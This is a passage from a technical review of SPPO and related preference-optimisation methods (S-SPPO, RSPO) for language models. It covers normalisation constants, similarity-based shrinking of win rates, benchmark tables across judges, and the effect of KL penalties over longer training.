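The length-controlled scores differ by less than one point at every iteration, so Wu and colleagues call SPPO robust to noise in the win rates. But a lower K also shrinks the targets. With a fully confident judge, the largest targets fall from ±400 to ±250. The final score still barely changed, as one would expect if training stops far from the targets and η mostly scales the gradient.

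The ablation is also the closest the paper comes to changing the constant. With K = 2, the two estimated win rates always add up to 1, so the winner's and loser's targets are equal and opposite on every prompt. With K = 5, they need not be. In the earlier case of one response that beats four tied ones, for example, the two targets average +150. Apart from the change of scale, moving from K = 5 to K = 2 is like shifting the constant by a different amount on each prompt. These shifts probably cancel out over many prompts, so the ablation does not measure the effect of a constant that is always too high or too low.

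No experiment in the SPPO paper changes only the constant. The comparison with IPO doesn't isolate the log-partition term either, because the two losses also differ in their step size at a given β and in what information they use from the judge. The IPO loss that Wu and colleagues state has the same target for every pair, no matter how narrowly one response wins, while SPPO's targets depend on the estimated win rates.

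A direct test would train SPPO with several values of the constant, such as 400, 500 and 600 at η = 1000, and keep all other settings fixed. Two runs with identical settings can differ by more than a point, so each value would need several runs.

### Confident wins between near-identical answers

*S-SPPO*, published at ICML 2026, examines the win rates themselves. It uses a small text-embedding model to turn the winning and losing responses into vectors, then measures their similarity in meaning, S, as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. An S of 1 means that the embedding model does not distinguish the two responses, and the method sets negative values to 0.

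If PairRM were well calibrated, its estimated win rates would approach one half as S approaches 1. *S-SPPO* found that they often stay far from one half even when S is above 0.9, and the pattern was the same with two other embedding models. But an embedding model can miss a difference that matters. For example, two solutions to an equation may differ by one minus sign, and a judge should strongly prefer the correct one. *S-SPPO* acknowledges this risk for mathematics and code.

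The method shrinks both targets on a prompt towards zero by replacing the estimated win rate p̂ with

p̂_c(y) = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (p̂(y) − 1/2).

At S = 0, the win rate and its target don't change. At S = 0.8, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.58, and its target at η = 1000 falls from +400 to +80. The formula produces an exact tie only at S = 1, although the plain-language summary of *S-SPPO* describes the adjustment as forcing a tie.

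Shrinking the win rates also makes SPPO's constant more accurate because it lowers their variance, as a less confident judge would. If the same S applies to every response to a prompt, the update on that prompt is an ordinary SPPO update with step size (1 − S)η. The table gives the normalisation error δ(x) for a strict ranking, which is the worst case.

| Step size η | S = 0 | S = 0.5 | S = 0.8 |
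|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 1000 | 493 | 244 | 95 |

At η = 1000, which *S-SPPO* also uses, the constant is still far from the true log-partition even for very similar answers, so a more accurate constant is unlikely to explain much of the method's benefit. With early stopping, shrinking the targets mainly gives less weight to prompts with similar answers.

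*S-SPPO* proves that the game remains constant-sum when each pair's probability is shrunk according to that pair's own similarity, but this version can increase the spread of the win rates. For example, if a policy gives A, B and C equally often, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then all three win rates are one half and η/2 is exactly right. If B and C have the same meaning and the method turns their match into a tie, the win rates become 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, and η/2 is slightly too small. The training algorithm avoids this because it uses a single S per prompt, the similarity of the winner and the loser.

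S-SPPO's second component is a penalty added to the loss when the model's internal representations of the winner and the loser are alike. *S-SPPO* presents this as protection against collapse, since a model that often sees targets near zero might stop distinguishing between responses.

### S-SPPO's scores and the two judges

*S-SPPO* used the same two base models, prompts and preference model as Wu and colleagues. For Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, it tested the SPPO models Wu and colleagues released. The table gives the scores after iterations 1, 2 and 3.

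| Benchmark and model | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, "GPT-4" judge, Mistral-7B | 24.79, 26.89, 28.53 | 24.28, 28.22, 30.84 |
| AlpacaEval, "GPT-4 Turbo" judge, Mistral-7B | 28.80, 32.60, 34.90 | 28.34, 34.89, 36.13 |
| AlpacaEval, "GPT-4" judge, Llama-3-8B | 31.73, 35.15, 38.77 | 31.33, 37.07, 40.95 |
| AlpacaEval, "GPT-4 Turbo" judge, Llama-3-8B | 35.69, 42.24, 44.79 | 38.18, 44.77, 47.46 |
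| MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |

SPPO's scores on Llama-3-8B fell slightly with each iteration on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. *S-SPPO* calls the Arena-Hard decline "a severe performance collapse", which is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points, because the standard error is about two points with 500 queries and a win rate near 30 per cent. The MT-Bench decline came entirely from the follow-up questions, where the score fell from 7.73 to 7.49, while the score on the opening questions rose from 8.29 to 8.36. Over the same three iterations, SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose by seven to nine points, depending on the judge.

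S-SPPO beats SPPO at the third iteration in every row of the table, by 1.2 to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval. Each gap is close to the difference between two SPPO runs, so the consistency is stronger evidence than the size of any one gap. *S-SPPO* also reports training Llama-3-8B with three different embedding models. The three runs reached final length-controlled win rates of 46.9, 47.5 and 47.7, all above SPPO's 44.8.

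The ablation, on Llama-3-8B with the "GPT-4 Turbo" judge, separates the two components.

| Shrunken targets | Penalty on similar representations | Win rate after iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 44.79 |
| yes | no | 46.16 |
| no | yes | 45.20 |
| yes | yes | 47.46 |

Shrinking the targets alone adds 1.4 points and the penalty alone adds 0.4, while both together add 2.7. With one run per row, the ablation cannot establish that the components reinforce each other. The 1.4 points are the only measured effect of a change that makes η/2 more accurate, but the same change also reduces noise and shifts weight between prompts.

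The choice of judge matters more than any of these differences. *S-SPPO* labels its two judges GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the AlpacaEval configuration it links for the first also has GPT-4 Turbo in its name, and the second is a newer version. The final S-SPPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 40.95 under the first judge and 47.46 under the second. The average answer length was 2,287 characters both times, so the judges probably read the same answers. Comparing scores across judges would make plain SPPO, which scored 44.79 under the second, look better than S-SPPO, which scored 40.95 under the first.

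SPPO's own scores for Llama-3-8B rise similarly, from 38.77 to 44.79. In this case the average length also changed, from 2,066 to 2,128 characters, so *S-SPPO* probably generated new answers from the released model.

Results can also differ between papers on benchmarks that don't use a judge model. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 75.89 to 74.91. *S-SPPO* reports that SPPO raised it from 76.4 to 78.2 under strict answer matching, and that S-SPPO raised it further to 78.9. Differences in how the two evaluations handle prompts or answers were enough to reverse the sign of a small effect.

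### Longer training and a pull towards the starting model

Tang and colleagues extended their replication of SPPO to nine iterations. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.17 in the third, then fell to 27.93 in the fifth and 24.47 in the ninth. Average length grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters. The nine iterations presumably used each of the three portions of prompts several times, which may explain some of the decline. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation against PairRM. If they are right, Wu and colleagues ended their re-ranking test too early to detect this over-optimisation.

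RSPO keeps SPPO's baseline of 1/2 and adds a penalty for moving away from the initial model. RSPO had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval than SPPO for all three base models.

| Base model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53 | 35.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77 | 43.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.54 | 51.83 |

The paper's abstract calls the third model "Gemma-2B", but the description of the experiments identifies it as Gemma2-2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. Its SPPO score is surprisingly high for a model a quarter the size of Llama-3-8B, and the gain of 1.3 points is within the range of two SPPO runs.

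The gain on Mistral-7B is much larger than that. Part of it may come from tuning the penalty, because Tang and colleagues compared several types and strengths by AlpacaEval score. A penalty on KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) alone gave 34.21, and a χ² penalty gave 29.97. The best result combined both directions of the KL divergence, and cutting the weight of one of them from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from 35.44 to 32.24. Even so, most of the gain remains with the simpler KL penalty. PairRM also ranked RSPO's third model above SPPO's in 57 per cent of comparisons on held-out prompts, so the added penalty did not worsen RSPO's results as judged by PairRM.

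SPPO's constant already pulls the policy towards π_t, but π_t changes at every iteration, so the model can still drift far from its starting point over nine iterations. RSPO's penalty is always measured against the same starting model. RSPO's success suggests that slow drift hurt SPPO, but comparing the two methods does not test the constant, because both use the same one.

Tang and colleagues also used self-BLEU to measure how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, with lower scores meaning more variety. SPPO's score barely changed over three iterations, from 0.751 to 0.758, so the trained policies evidently stayed far from the exact update at η = 1000. With the KL penalty alone, the score fell to 0.691 by the third iteration.

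All these comparisons with SPPO use UltraFeedback prompts, and nearly all use PairRM to set the training targets. *S-SPPO* also used PairRM's win rates to choose which model to carry forward. GPT-4 models judged most of the results. Wu and colleagues regard human evaluation as the standard but used GPT-4 because human judging is hard to scale and reproduce.

Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a larger preference model, GPM-8B (eight billion parameters), instead of PairRM (0.4 billion), and left the loss and its constant unchanged. This raised SPPO's score by roughly five points, to about the same as RSPO's score with PairRM, which was 43.66.
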